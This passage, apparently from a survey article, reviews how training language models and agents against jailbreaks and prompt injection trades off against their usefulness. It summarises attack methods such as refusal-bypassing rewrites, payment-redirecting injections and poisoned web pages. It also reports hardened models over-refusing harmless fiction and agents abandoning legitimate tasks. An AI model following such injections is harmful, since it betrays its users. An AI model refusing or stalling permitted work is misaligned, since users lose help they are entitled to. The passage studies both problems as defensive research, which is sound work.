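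On Llama 2, LAT stopped nearly every attack, but the model's GSM8K score fell to 7.7% and its conversation grade to 1.89. LPA preserved the model's scores mainly because it changed little, and GCG still succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 40% before training. Le and colleagues state that LPA's worst loss was 0.9%, but its conversation grade on Llama 3 fell by about 8%. When they tuned LPA harder for robustness, TAP's success rate fell by another three points and the conversation grade dropped to 4.67.

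Le and colleagues also tested the models on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful. LPA refused 97.3% of them and LAT 99.6%. They present LPA as better calibrated, but it answered only about 27 prompts in a thousand, compared with four for LAT. LPA barely lowers Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K, but it makes the model close to useless for someone with sensitive but legitimate questions. It is unclear how much of the refusal comes from the training, because they give no figure for the model without it. Al Hasan and Biswas measured a refusal rate of 11% for the unmodified Llama-3-8B on OR-Bench as a whole, but the rate on the hard prompts would presumably be higher.

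### Refusing fiction and role-play

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, looked at which harmless prompts a hardened model refuses. In CHASE, one language model learns to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama-3.1-8B complies, and Llama then trains on the successful rewrites. The attacking model sees no examples of known jailbreaks. Its reward is

R = (success in getting past the refusal) × (match between the answer and the original request)

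Multiplication matters because, if the program added the two scores, the attacker could earn a partial reward by turning the request into something harmless.

Llama first learns to prefer refusing these rewrites through reinforcement learning. It then trains on its own best refusals and on ordinary questions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. Across five attacks it had not trained against, the harmfulness score of its answers fell from 0.479 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1.

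The hardened model refused none of 100 new Alpaca prompts, but these came from the same dataset as the harmless examples in its training. On XSTest, it answered only 44.4% of the safe prompts. (The paper has no XSTest figure for the original model, but in Al Hasan and Biswas's tests it refused fewer than one in ten.) The refusals had a clear pattern:

| Kind of harmless prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
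| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with two meanings | 44% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Games and fiction | 8% |

Each kind has only 25 prompts, so 8% is two answers, but the difference between factual and fictional prompts is far too large to be due to chance. Many jailbreaks ask the model to play a character or continue a story, and the attacking model also learned to do this. Llama seems to have learned to treat the fictional framing itself as a warning sign. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable trade-off for blocking a common type of attack. It might be acceptable to a company that runs a tax helpline, but not to a novelist.

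The losses extended beyond fiction. The MT-Bench grade fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest drops in mathematics, science and the humanities, while coding changed little. Two more rounds of attack and training lowered the harmfulness score to 0.115, but the paper doesn't report how they affected XSTest or MT-Bench scores.

### Practising recovery from unnecessary doubt

If training on refusals makes a model too cautious, training it on examples of overcoming that caution might help. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AdvChain* with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They observed that a small mistake early in the reasoning could grow until it led the model to help an attacker or refuse a harmless request.

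Their 1,000 training examples therefore contain deliberate mistakes, each followed by a correction. In 800, the model starts to justify a harmful request and then stops. In the other 200, it starts to refuse a harmless request, then corrects the false alarm and helps. Another model writes the mistakes in advance, so unlike CAT, the training doesn't search for the worst case.

On DeepSeek-R1-7B, AdvChain reduced the success rate of direct harmful requests from 51.0% to 4.5%, and that of a set of jailbreaks from 26.0% to 9.0%. The model refused 18.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 16.8% before training, a difference of three prompts. STAR-1, which uses the same number of examples but only flawless reasoning, was less robust to both direct requests and jailbreaks, and refused 42.0% of the harmless prompts. RealSafe-R1, which uses 15 times as much data, was slightly more robust than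 AdvChain but refused 66.4% of the harmless prompts.

Mathematics and coding scores changed little. Across two models and three tests, one score rose by 0.6 points and the other five fell by 0.6 to 2.0. Each fall could be chance, but five out of six suggest a slight loss. When Zhu and colleagues varied the mixture and kept the total at 1,000 examples, more examples of resisting temptation made the model more robust, and more examples of overcoming doubt reduced over-refusal. AdvChain therefore still has a trade-off between robustness and over-refusal, although it does better on both than most of its rivals.

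The exact refusal rates depend on how refusals are scored. Zhu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which may have included some helpful answers that contained an apology or a warning. Al Hasan and Biswas asked a language model to judge each answer and found that the untrained DeepSeek-R1-7B refused no harmless XSTest prompts.

### Why 21 models show no overall trade-off

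Al Hasan and Biswas compared 21 open models on OR-Bench, which includes both harmless and harmful prompts. They found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. If robustness causes over-refusal, one might expect a clear negative correlation.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts obeyed |
|---|---|---|
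| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit the expected trade-off, but Qwen did well on both measures, and Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. This is possible because models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as in how readily they refuse.

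A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose a model gives every prompt a suspicion score and refuses when the score is above a threshold t. Harmless prompts have scores with a mean of 0, harmful prompts have scores with a mean of d, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then

over-refusal = 1 − Φ(t), harmful compliance = Φ(t − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With d = 2 and t = 1, both rates are 16%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers over-refusal to 7% but raises harmful compliance to 31%, which is the trade-off within one model. A better model with d = 3 and the same threshold of 1.5 has a rate of 7% on both. In a group of models that differ in both t and d, the two effects can cancel out and leave no correlation.

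The correlation of −0.032 is also uncertain, because with 21 models its 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. Without Airavata, an outlier, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.40, in the direction expected from a trade-off. Measurement error may also weaken the correlation. Across the models, two judging models' scores for over-refusal correlated closely (r = 0.990), but their scores for compliance with harmful prompts correlated much less (r = 0.356). The prompts were fixed, so a low rate of harmful compliance on them doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks.

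Dékány and colleagues studied the trade-off between robustness and usefulness by gradually changing a single model. They stored what Zephyr had learned from MixAT in a separate set of weights and multiplied these weights by factors from 0 to 1.5. Attacks succeeded less often as the factor rose. Between 0.5 and 1, the model was quite robust and had lost little usefulness, but above 1, it increasingly refused harmless requests.

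## Defending agents that read untrusted text

A chat model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, because the person asking is the attacker. Agents face a harder problem because the attacker can be someone other than the user. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web search or an email program and reading what they return. Anyone who can edit a web page or send an email can put instructions in that text. Prompt injection occurs when the agent follows these instructions.

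Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the rent bill in his inbox, and another email contains instructions to send money to a stranger. If the agent stops as soon as it reads the second email, it blocks the attack but doesn't pay the rent.

### Counting completed tasks

AgentDojo, a common test, simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. After each run, a program checks the result, such as whether the right payment went out. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when it isn't attacked. Utility under attack is the share it completes when its tools return injected text.

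Attack success rate means little without these two figures, since it is zero for an agent that never does anything. Knowledge tests such as MMLU would also not detect an agent that stops before the last step. Nor can an agent ignore every instruction in a tool's output. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a website that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox, which the agent has to provide to finish the job.

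### What standard training cost

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to generate injections that fooled each model, then trained the models to resist them in two ways. In supervised training, the model copied the steps its untrained version took on the same task without the injection. In reinforcement learning, it attempted the task and earned a reward only if it completed the user's task and ignored the attacker's. Both kinds of training included some tasks without attacks.

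Training used tasks from another test, AgentDyn. The table shows, as percentages, benign utility on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and the highest success rate among three unfamiliar attacks.

| Model | Training attacks | Benign, before | Benign, supervised | Benign, reinforcement | Attack success, supervised | Attack success, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 61.86 | 49.48 | 54.64 | 15.0 | 27.5 |
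| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 61.86 | 53.61 | 60.82 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 40.21 | 15.46 | 29.90 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 40.21 | 16.49 | 25.77 | 20.0 | 27.5 |

After supervised training, Qwen lost 8 to 12 of the 60 tasks it had completed, and Llama lost 23 or 24 of its 39. Each task is worth about one point, and the standard error of each score is about five points or a little less, so Qwen's smallest loss overall, a single task, is indistinguishable from chance. Llama's losses under supervised training are far too large to be chance.

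Reinforcement learning preserved more benign utility in every row, but it left the models easier to attack. The attack figures come from only 40 pairs of a user task and an attack, so each pair counts for 2.5 percentage points. Some of the supervised models' apparent robustness may also come from inactivity. A model that completes 15% of its tasks often stops early, perhaps before it can carry out an attacker's instruction.

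### Why copying recorded steps can cost more

A model trained on text from another writer picks up that writer's habits along with the intended behaviour. Dhouib and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, to resist injections using different methods. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each copy's next-word predictions had drifted from the original's on 500 ordinary questions. Supervised training shifted the predictions 44 times as far as their own method did, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, shifted them 29 times as far. They don't claim that the drift caused the lost tasks.

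But in the PIPETTE experiment, the recorded steps came from the model itself before training, so a foreign style can't be the whole explanation. A recording gives no feedback when the model departs from it, as He and colleagues point out. The model practises each step only after a series of correct ones. If it starts to abandon tasks whenever a harmless email contains a command, nothing in the recording corrects it.

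Dhouib and colleagues found such behaviour in agents hardened by both older methods. In one example, the user asked the agent to change a password without further help. The original model fetched the verification code through its tools and finished the task, but the hardened model stopped and asked the user for the code. This is a form of over-refusal, and it probably arises because training often penalises following instructions in tool outputs and seldom rewards it.

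### Why reinforcement learning did not always help

The reward in He and colleagues' experiment was

reward = U × (1 − I)

where U is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and I is 1 if it completed the injected one. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up one step too early gets 0, the same as an agent that sends the money to the thief. The two mistakes need different corrections, but the score doesn't show which step was wrong.

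The training method also compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns from the differences in their scores. If every attempt fails, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. Llama completed only 40% of the AgentDojo tasks even before training, so it may have failed every attempt at many tasks.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss on a much stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in *SecOPD*. Reinforcement learning lowered the model's benign utility on AgentDojo from 92.8% to 82.5%. The reward depended only on whether the answer followed the injection, so on attacked examples the model got no extra reward for finishing the user's task.

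Their alternative, SecOPD, scores every token of the answer. The model in training sees the injected text, while a frozen copy of the original model sees the same task without it. The score for a token is

log p(token | clean text, original model) − log p(token | injected text, model in training)

If an answer deals with the user's question and then obeys the injection, the first part can score well and the second badly. With SecOPD, benign utility was 90.7%, a loss of two tasks. But when He and colleagues tested the published SecOPD model on a slightly different version of AgentDojo, it scored 84.54%, against 93.81% for the original model, a loss of nine tasks. The measured loss of utility can evidently depend on who sets up the test.

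### PIPETTE's own method

PIPETTE changes both the attacks used for training and the training itself:

1. An attack program writes injections, and earns more for a successful one if it uses a strategy that earlier injections did not.
2. The agent learns to make two checks before each action: whether the latest tool output tries to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request.
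3. The agent practises on attacked and unattacked tasks, with rewards for the outcome and for making the checks.
4. On attacked tasks, each token also gets its own score.

In step 4, the program calculates each token's probability twice, once with a hidden note telling the agent to ignore the injection and once with a note telling it to obey. If a token has a 40% probability with the first note and 10% with the second, its score is log(0.40/0.10), or about 1.4, and training makes that token more likely. A token with a higher probability with the second note gets a negative score.

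The next table gives the AgentDojo results in per cent. The attack columns are averages over five fixed attacks, each run on 420 pairs of a user task and an injected task.

| Model | Benign, before | Benign, after | Utility under attack, before | Utility under attack, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.86 | 64.95 | 44.48 | 57.86 | 33.29 | 0.48 |
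| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.21 | 41.24 | 33.05 | 39.05 | 13.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.52 | 49.48 | 25.00 | 24.19 | 47.29 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.81 | 92.78 | 78.95 | 81.19 | 17.71 | 0.48 |

Benign utility changed by at most three of the 97 tasks, and rose as often as it fell. These results show no consistent loss, but 97 tasks are too few to rule out a drop of several percentage points.

He and colleagues also let an attacker revise its injections about 250 times per task while watching the defended agent. Hardening reduced the success rate of the stronger of two such attacks from 70% to 5% of 40 task pairs on Qwen3.6-27B, and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. Simple attacks had already worked on Qwen3-4B for all 40 pairs, so these rates come from a stress test and don't estimate how often attacks succeed in general. The hardened Qwen3.6-27B also completed three fewer of the 40 user tasks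 under this attack.

The new attacks alone prevented much of the loss in completed tasks. After ordinary supervised training on them, Llama completed 10 fewer tasks, compared with 23 or 24 fewer before, and the highest attack success rate fell to 5%. This may be because a model trained on repetitive attacks can rely on a crude rule, such as stopping at anything that looks like a command, which is less useful when the attacks are varied.

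On Qwen3-4B, adding the checks to plain reinforcement learning raised utility under one attack from 45.48% to 56.90%, but the model completed only one more task with no attack. Adding the token scores as well let it complete four more tasks with no attack, a gain that could be chance.

Again, no model was trained in the same way on unattacked tasks alone. AgentDyn and AgentDojo share tools for email, calendars and banking, so practice with those tools may have hidden a small loss caused by the defence. Such practice may also explain why Gemma's score on a test of office tasks rose from 55.9% to 61.5% after Dhouib and colleagues trained it with their defence.

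### The same defence on different models

RAISED, the method of Dhouib and colleagues, starts with tasks that the model has written and solved itself. Many require acting on legitimate instructions in a tool's output. The model then learns to give the same next-word probabilities with an injection present as its original version gave without one. It also learns to match the original on clean text, which limits how far its behaviour drifts from the original's.

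They compared it with SecAlign++, a form of preference training. The table shows benign utility in per cent.

| Model | Test | Undefended | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | AgentDojo | 84.5 | 77.3 | 83.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | AgentDyn | 61.7 | 45.6 | 60.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | AgentDojo | 48.5 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | AgentDyn | 25.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | AgentDojo | 88.7 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
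| Qwen3.8-27B | AgentDyn | 66.7 | 70.0 | 68.3 |

SecAlign++ lowered Gemma's score on AgentDyn by 16 points but did not lower Qwen3.8-27B's, so the loss on one model is a poor guide to the loss on another. Attacks succeeded at most 1.9% of the time with RAISED and at most 7.8% with SecAlign++, but these figures cover only fixed attacks.

The length of training also matters. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled the SecAlign++ training of Nemotron, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%. But the score on one Python programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%, while another stayed at about 86%, and a mathematics score fell from 75.0% to 66.1%. Measuring only attack success would have favoured the longer training and hidden these losses. Dhouib and colleagues used the shorter training for the comparison above.

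Two other recent papers also report little or no loss of utility. *SecPO* (2026) found similar utility before and after adversarial training on nine benchmarks. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), the benign utility of Llama-3.1-8B on AgentDojo's banking tasks rose from 25.00% to 43.75%, while attack success fell from 27.08% to 5.56%. The utility percentages fit a set of 16 tasks, so the rise would be from four completed tasks to seven.

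### A detector outside the agent

A developer can also leave the agent alone and filter what it reads. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a small detector called CAD, which deletes suspicious sentences from a tool's output before the agent sees them. CAD represents each sentence s by two sets of numbers placed side by side:

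φ(s) and φ(request + full text) − φ(request + text without s)

Here φ turns text into an embedding. The first part describes the sentence alone, and the second describes what it adds to the user's request and the surrounding text. "Send the payment today" may be normal in a reply about an unpaid bill but suspicious in a restaurant review. A small neural network uses both parts to estimate the probability that the sentence is malicious, and CAD deletes the sentence if that probability exceeds 50%.

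For adversarial training, Liu and colleagues made altered malicious examples in two ways. They either shifted the embeddings in the direction that most misled the detector, or had a language model paraphrase the injected sentences. The training loss was

α × (loss on altered examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on original examples)

so α sets the weight on robustness. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds in response to the defended agent's behaviour. All figures are percentages.

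| Detector | AgentDojo, benign | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDyn, benign | AgentDyn, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 35.1 |
| CAD, original examples only | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.1% | 58.8 | 8.1 | 27.8 | 10.4 |
| Paraphrases, α = 1% | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| Paraphrases, α = 5% | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Embeddings, α = 1% | 49.4 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
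| Embeddings, α = 5% | 44.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 2.9 |

At the setting that stopped every attack on AgentDojo, the agent's task completion rate was 24 percentage points lower than with no detector. This is a large loss, though Liu and colleagues call it modest. On AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and whose examples were not used to train the detector, the same setting made the agent almost useless. Shifted embeddings worked about as well as paraphrases at the lower weight.

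The deletion threshold should also control the balance, since a higher threshold deletes fewer sentences. But benign utility on AgentDyn did not rise steadily with the threshold. It was 18.3% at a threshold of 25%, 36.7% at 50% and 23.3% at 75%. AgentDyn has only 20 tasks in each of its three groups, so luck may explain part of the peak at 50%. The row for α = 0.1%, an average of three training runs, also suggests that luck affected the results, because such a small weight should hardly change the detector.

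Moving the defence into a separate detector leaves the agent's weights unchanged, so the agent writes, calculates and programs as before when it reads no outside text. It does worse on tasks that depend on a sentence the detector has deleted, which it can't recover by reasoning. The losses therefore vary with the kind of work. CAD without adversarial training did not lower scores on banking tasks, but lowered them by 15 points on travel, GitHub and shopping tasks. A developer can choose a different α for each kind of work, which is harder with a single trained agent.

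The detector DataFilter preserved more benign utility than CAD on both tests, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded. Another detector, ProtectAI, reduced benign utility on AgentDyn to zero. Measuring only benign utility can also hide some of the harm a detector does. In He and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard left Qwen3-4B's benign utility intact but cut its utility under attack from 44.48% to 25.52%, because it discards all of a suspicious output, including useful information.

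Measured by completed tasks alone, CAD without adversarial training helps on AgentDojo only if more than half of tasks are attacked. It never helps on AgentDyn, where the agent completed fewer tasks with it even under attack. The argument for using it is that one successful attack, such as a payment to a thief, can do more harm than many unfinished tasks.

### A cautious prompt for search agents

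The simplest defence is to tell the agent to be careful. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested this on ten models that search the web to answer shoppers' questions. They mixed pages praising invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real pages. The added pages contained false facts but no instructions, so this isn't strictly prompt injection. It is closer to the attacks on demonstrations, which corrupt the supporting material but leave the input intact.

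Bi and colleagues tested a defensive prompt that told agents to treat unfamiliar brands with caution, check important claims against independent sources and admit uncertainty. They measured how often agents recommended an invented brand after seeing it. Across all the planted pages, this rate fell for every model, but by very different amounts. It hardly fell for GPT-5.6-sol, while for Kimi-K3 it fell from between 32% and 38%, depending on how convincing the pages were, to between 11% and 24%.

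Another model, GPT-5.5, scored the usefulness of each answer as 0, 1 or 2. The average score with planted pages present fell for all ten models, by between 0.01 (GLM-4.7-Flash) and 0.27 (Claude Opus 4.8). The scoring may have produced some of this apparent trade-off. The judge saw the question, the pages the agent had read and the answer, but didn't know which brands were invented, so it could reward a confident recommendation of a product that doesn't exist. With the ordinary prompt, every model scored higher when planted pages were present than when they were absent, which is hard to explain if the judge was measuring real help to a shopper.

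On clean pages, the defensive prompt raised the usefulness score for four models, lowered it for five and left it unchanged for one, with an average change close to zero. On the questions with planted pages, however, the cautious agents made 1.8 more tool calls on average and used about a quarter more tokens.

Defensive prompts can lower performance more on some tasks than on others. Dhouib and colleagues tested a prompt that repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text. It lowered Gemma's score on AgentDojo by one point, but on a test of long conversations with many tool calls, it lowered the score from 57.0% to 33.0% with no attacker present. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B's score on the long-conversation test fell only from 50.0% to 46.0% with the same prompt.

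## A case where the cost can be calculated

An experiment in which a defence lowers clean accuracy can't show whether a better defence would have avoided the loss. For some simplified tasks, one can calculate the best accuracy that any classifier could reach, with and without an attack. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies such a task, using a simplified relative of a language model that learns to classify from demonstrations. The attacker alters only the input to be classified, not the demonstrations.

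### The setting

Each input x is a list of numerical features, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs labelled +1 follow a normal distribution with mean u, and those labelled −1 follow one with mean −u. Both distributions have covariance S, whose diagonal holds the variance of each feature. The attacker may move an input by any distance up to R. R must be smaller than the length of u, because otherwise the attacker could cancel the difference between the two classes.

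A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and answers with the sign of the total, w·x. Its answer is right when y(w·x) is positive. This quantity has mean u·w and variance wᵀSw, and the attacker's most damaging move lowers it by R‖w‖. The accuracy is therefore

Φ( (u·w − R‖w‖) / √(wᵀSw) )

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Setting R to zero gives clean accuracy.

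Without an attack, the best weights are S⁻¹u. If the features are independent, this means dividing each feature's mean by its variance, so a weak feature (one with a small mean) still gets a large weight if it hardly varies. Under attack, the best weights are

h = (S + tI)⁻¹u, where t solves t‖(S + tI)⁻¹u‖ = R

and I is the identity matrix. The number t is zero without an attack and grows with R. It acts like extra variance added to every feature, which matters most for features that had little to begin with. A classifier that relies on a weak but steady feature is easy to fool, because a small move is enough to wipe out that feature's signal.

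No classifier, linear or not, can be more accurate than h under attack. The attacker's best move against h shifts the mean of the +1 class from u to u − th, which equals Sh. The best classifier for two classes with means Sh and −Sh has the weights S⁻¹(Sh), which equal h. If the attacker makes this same move against every classifier, none can be more accurate than h. Kumano credits earlier work for the formula, and the new results concern whether a transformer can learn to use it.

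### A worked example

Let u = (1, 0.5), let the two variances be 1 and 0.05, and let R = 0.5. The first feature is strong but noisy, and a classifier that used it alone would have 84.1% accuracy. The second has half the mean but a standard deviation of only 0.22, so a classifier that used it alone would have 98.7% accuracy.

For the rule that is best on clean inputs:

1. The weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.5/0.05 = 10.
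2. The mean of y(w·x) is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.
3. The variance is 1 × 1² + 0.05 × 10² = 6, so the standard deviation is 2.449.
4. Clean accuracy is Φ(6/2.449) = 99.3%.
5. The attacker can subtract 0.5 × √(1² + 10²) = 5.025, so accuracy under attack is Φ(0.975/2.449) = 65.5%.

Almost all of the attacker's move goes into the second feature, whose mean drops from 0.5 to nearly zero.

For the rule that is best under attack:

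1. Trying different values of t gives about 0.33. The weights are then 1/1.33 = 0.752 and 0.5/0.38 = 1.316, with length 1.516, and 0.33 × 1.516 = 0.5, as required.
2. The mean is 0.752 + 0.658 = 1.410, and the standard deviation is 0.807.
3. Clean accuracy is Φ(1.410/0.807) = 96.0%.
4. The attacker can subtract 0.5 × 1.516 = 0.758, so accuracy under attack is Φ(0.652/0.807) = 79.0%.

The robust rule loses 3.3 points on clean inputs and gains 13.6 under attack, so it improves overall accuracy once about 20% of inputs are attacked. The next table adds a compromise with t = 0.1, which is the best rule against a weaker attacker (R of about 0.35), and a rule that ignores the second feature. All four rules face the full attack, with R = 0.5.

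| Rule | Weights | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean inputs | 1, 10 | 99.3% | 65.5% |
| Compromise, t = 0.1 | 0.91, 3.33 | 98.6% | 76.5% |
| Best under attack | 0.75, 1.32 | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| First feature only | 1, 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% |

The compromise achieves most of the robustness while losing 0.7 points of clean accuracy, and it is better than the clean rule once about 6% of inputs are attacked. Moving from the compromise to the most robust rule loses as much clean accuracy as it gains under attack, so it is better only if at least about half of all inputs are attacked. Dropping the vulnerable feature altogether gives lower accuracy than the robust rule on both clean and attacked inputs, so the feature is worth some weight even though an attacker can tamper with it.

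Now let both variances be 1, so that S is the identity matrix. The clean rule's weights are u and the robust rule's are u/(1 + t). These point in the same direction, so both rules give the same answers and score 86.8% on clean inputs and 73.2% under attack. There is no trade-off, although clean accuracy is lower than before because the second feature is no longer reliable. In general, the trade-off appears only if the features that carry the signal differ in variance.

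### What a transformer learns from clean demonstrations

Kumano's model is a simplified transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It uses linear attention, which leaves out softmax, a step real models use to set how much each part of the prompt counts. The model receives N demonstrations and one input to classify. A random rotation mixes the features differently in each task, so the model can't memorise one set of weights and has to work out the right direction from the demonstrations.

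The model is pretrained on many such tasks. In standard pretraining the inputs to classify are clean, while in adversarial pretraining the attacker perturbs each one to maximise the loss, as in the min-max objective for text classifiers. After pretraining, the model's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to new tasks only through demonstrations.

Such a model can find the robust weights without inverting a matrix. With L layers, it can form combinations of u, Su, S²u, …, Sᴸ⁻¹u. Two layers are enough in the worked example, because the robust weights equal 2.73u − 1.98Su. In general, the proof requires at least r layers, where r is the number of different variances among the directions that carry signal.

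With enough layers, adversarial pretraining brings the error under attack arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T + 1/N, up to a constant factor, where T is the number of pretraining tasks. The theorem assumes that training finds the best parameters, which may not happen in practice. Kumano also proves a version for gradient-based training, but only for a two-layer model in which one matrix is trained and r is at most 2.

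Standard pretraining falls short of the best accuracy under attack by a fixed amount whenever there is an attacker and r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations. In the worked example, it would lead to the rule that scores 65.5% under attack, 13.6 points below the best. Under the same conditions, adversarial pretraining lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount, 3.3 points in the example. More data can't remove this loss, because the model has already found the best robust rule and that rule is less accurate on clean inputs.

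The theorem about standard pretraining covers only clean demonstrations, so it doesn't rule out DARD, which also uses attacked ones. The theorem is consistent with the finding that ordinary retrieved examples protected LLaMA-2 only a little.

Robust prediction also needs more demonstrations. When the number of features d is large, one demonstration is enough to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error on clean inputs. Attacked inputs require a number proportional to √d, which is on the order of a hundred for 10,000 features. This comparison assumes a severe attack. The distance between the classes grows with √d, which makes the clean task trivially easy, but the attacker also grows strong enough to cancel all but a constant part of that distance.

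### Simulated data and images

Kumano tested the theory on simulated tasks with 100 features, ten of which carried signal. The weakest signals were the most reliable for their size, so the clean and robust rules had to differ. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs, for ten-layer models pretrained on 1,000 tasks.

| Demonstrations | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
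|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6 | 63.5 | 84.8 | 67.8 |
| 50 | 95.1 | 52.8 | 92.4 | 75.5 |
| 100 | 98.0 | 45.1 | 93.6 | 76.6 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 45.1 | 94.0 | 77.6 |

With ten demonstrations, adversarial pretraining cost nothing. The cost appeared as the number of demonstrations rose, and settled at a little over four points. Presumably, ten examples are too few for either model to pick out the weak but reliable features. With more examples the standard model finds them, becoming more accurate on clean inputs and easier to attack. (Its accuracy under attack varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 21 points.)

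The image experiments used six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object, given 50 labelled examples of each. The kinds used in the test had not appeared in pretraining. Accuracies are percentages, again averaged over five runs.

| Images | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
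| Caltech-256 | 78.0 | 23.8 | 74.6 | 62.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4 | 27.6 | 67.0 | 52.8 |

On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining improves overall accuracy once about 8% of inputs are attacked. It lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points, but that is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of runs are treated as independent, so the drop could be chance. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy falls by 10.4 points, which is too large to dismiss, and pretraining improves overall accuracy only once about 29% of inputs are attacked. The robust model's accuracy on attacked Tiny ImageNet images was barely above 50%.

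The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each adversarial model started from the finished standard model and so had more training in total. The extra training may have hidden some of the loss in clean accuracy. The attacks also altered a compressed list of 512 numbers representing each picture, rather than the picture itself, and an altered list may not match any real image.

### When the attacker alters the demonstrations

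In Kumano's setting the demonstrations are always clean. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which the attacker rewrites some demonstrations and leaves the input alone. The task is regression, or predicting a number instead of a class. Each demonstration pairs 20 features with a number calculated from them by a hidden linear rule, and a prompt holds 40 such pairs. The attacker wants to make the model output a chosen number.

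An attacker can provably force any output from a one-layer linear transformer by replacing a single demonstration pair. Such a model has learned to do something close to one step of gradient descent, so its prediction is roughly the average of each demonstration's label multiplied by its similarity to the input. Suppose there are 40 demonstrations and one of them has a similarity of 2. That pair contributes its label times 2, divided by 40, so the attacker can raise the prediction by 3 by raising the label by 60. A label so far out of line would look suspicious to a person, but the model has no way to detect and discard outliers.

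Eight-layer models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, were also vulnerable. An attacker could usually bring the model's output very close to a chosen number by changing the features of one pair, but generally had to alter several pairs when changing labels. Anwar and colleagues then trained these models on attacked prompts, which made them more robust. Training against three altered pairs also helped against seven. A short period of adversarial fine-tuning worked about as well as adversarial training from the start.

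Clean accuracy fell moderately when the attacker altered only labels during training, and very little when it altered features, or features and labels together. With the full 40 pairs in the prompt, even the moderate loss isn't inherent in the task. The labels contain no noise, so 20 sound pairs determine the hidden rule. If seven of the 40 pairs are false, any rule that fits 33 pairs must fit at least 26 sound ones, so it must be the true rule. A perfect solver could therefore ignore the false pairs and lose no accuracy on clean prompts. However, finding the false pairs is a hard computing problem, and the model has to learn a method that works in a single pass. Shorter prompts may not have enough spare pairs, so some loss may be unavoidable.

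### The dispute over whether the trade-off is inherent

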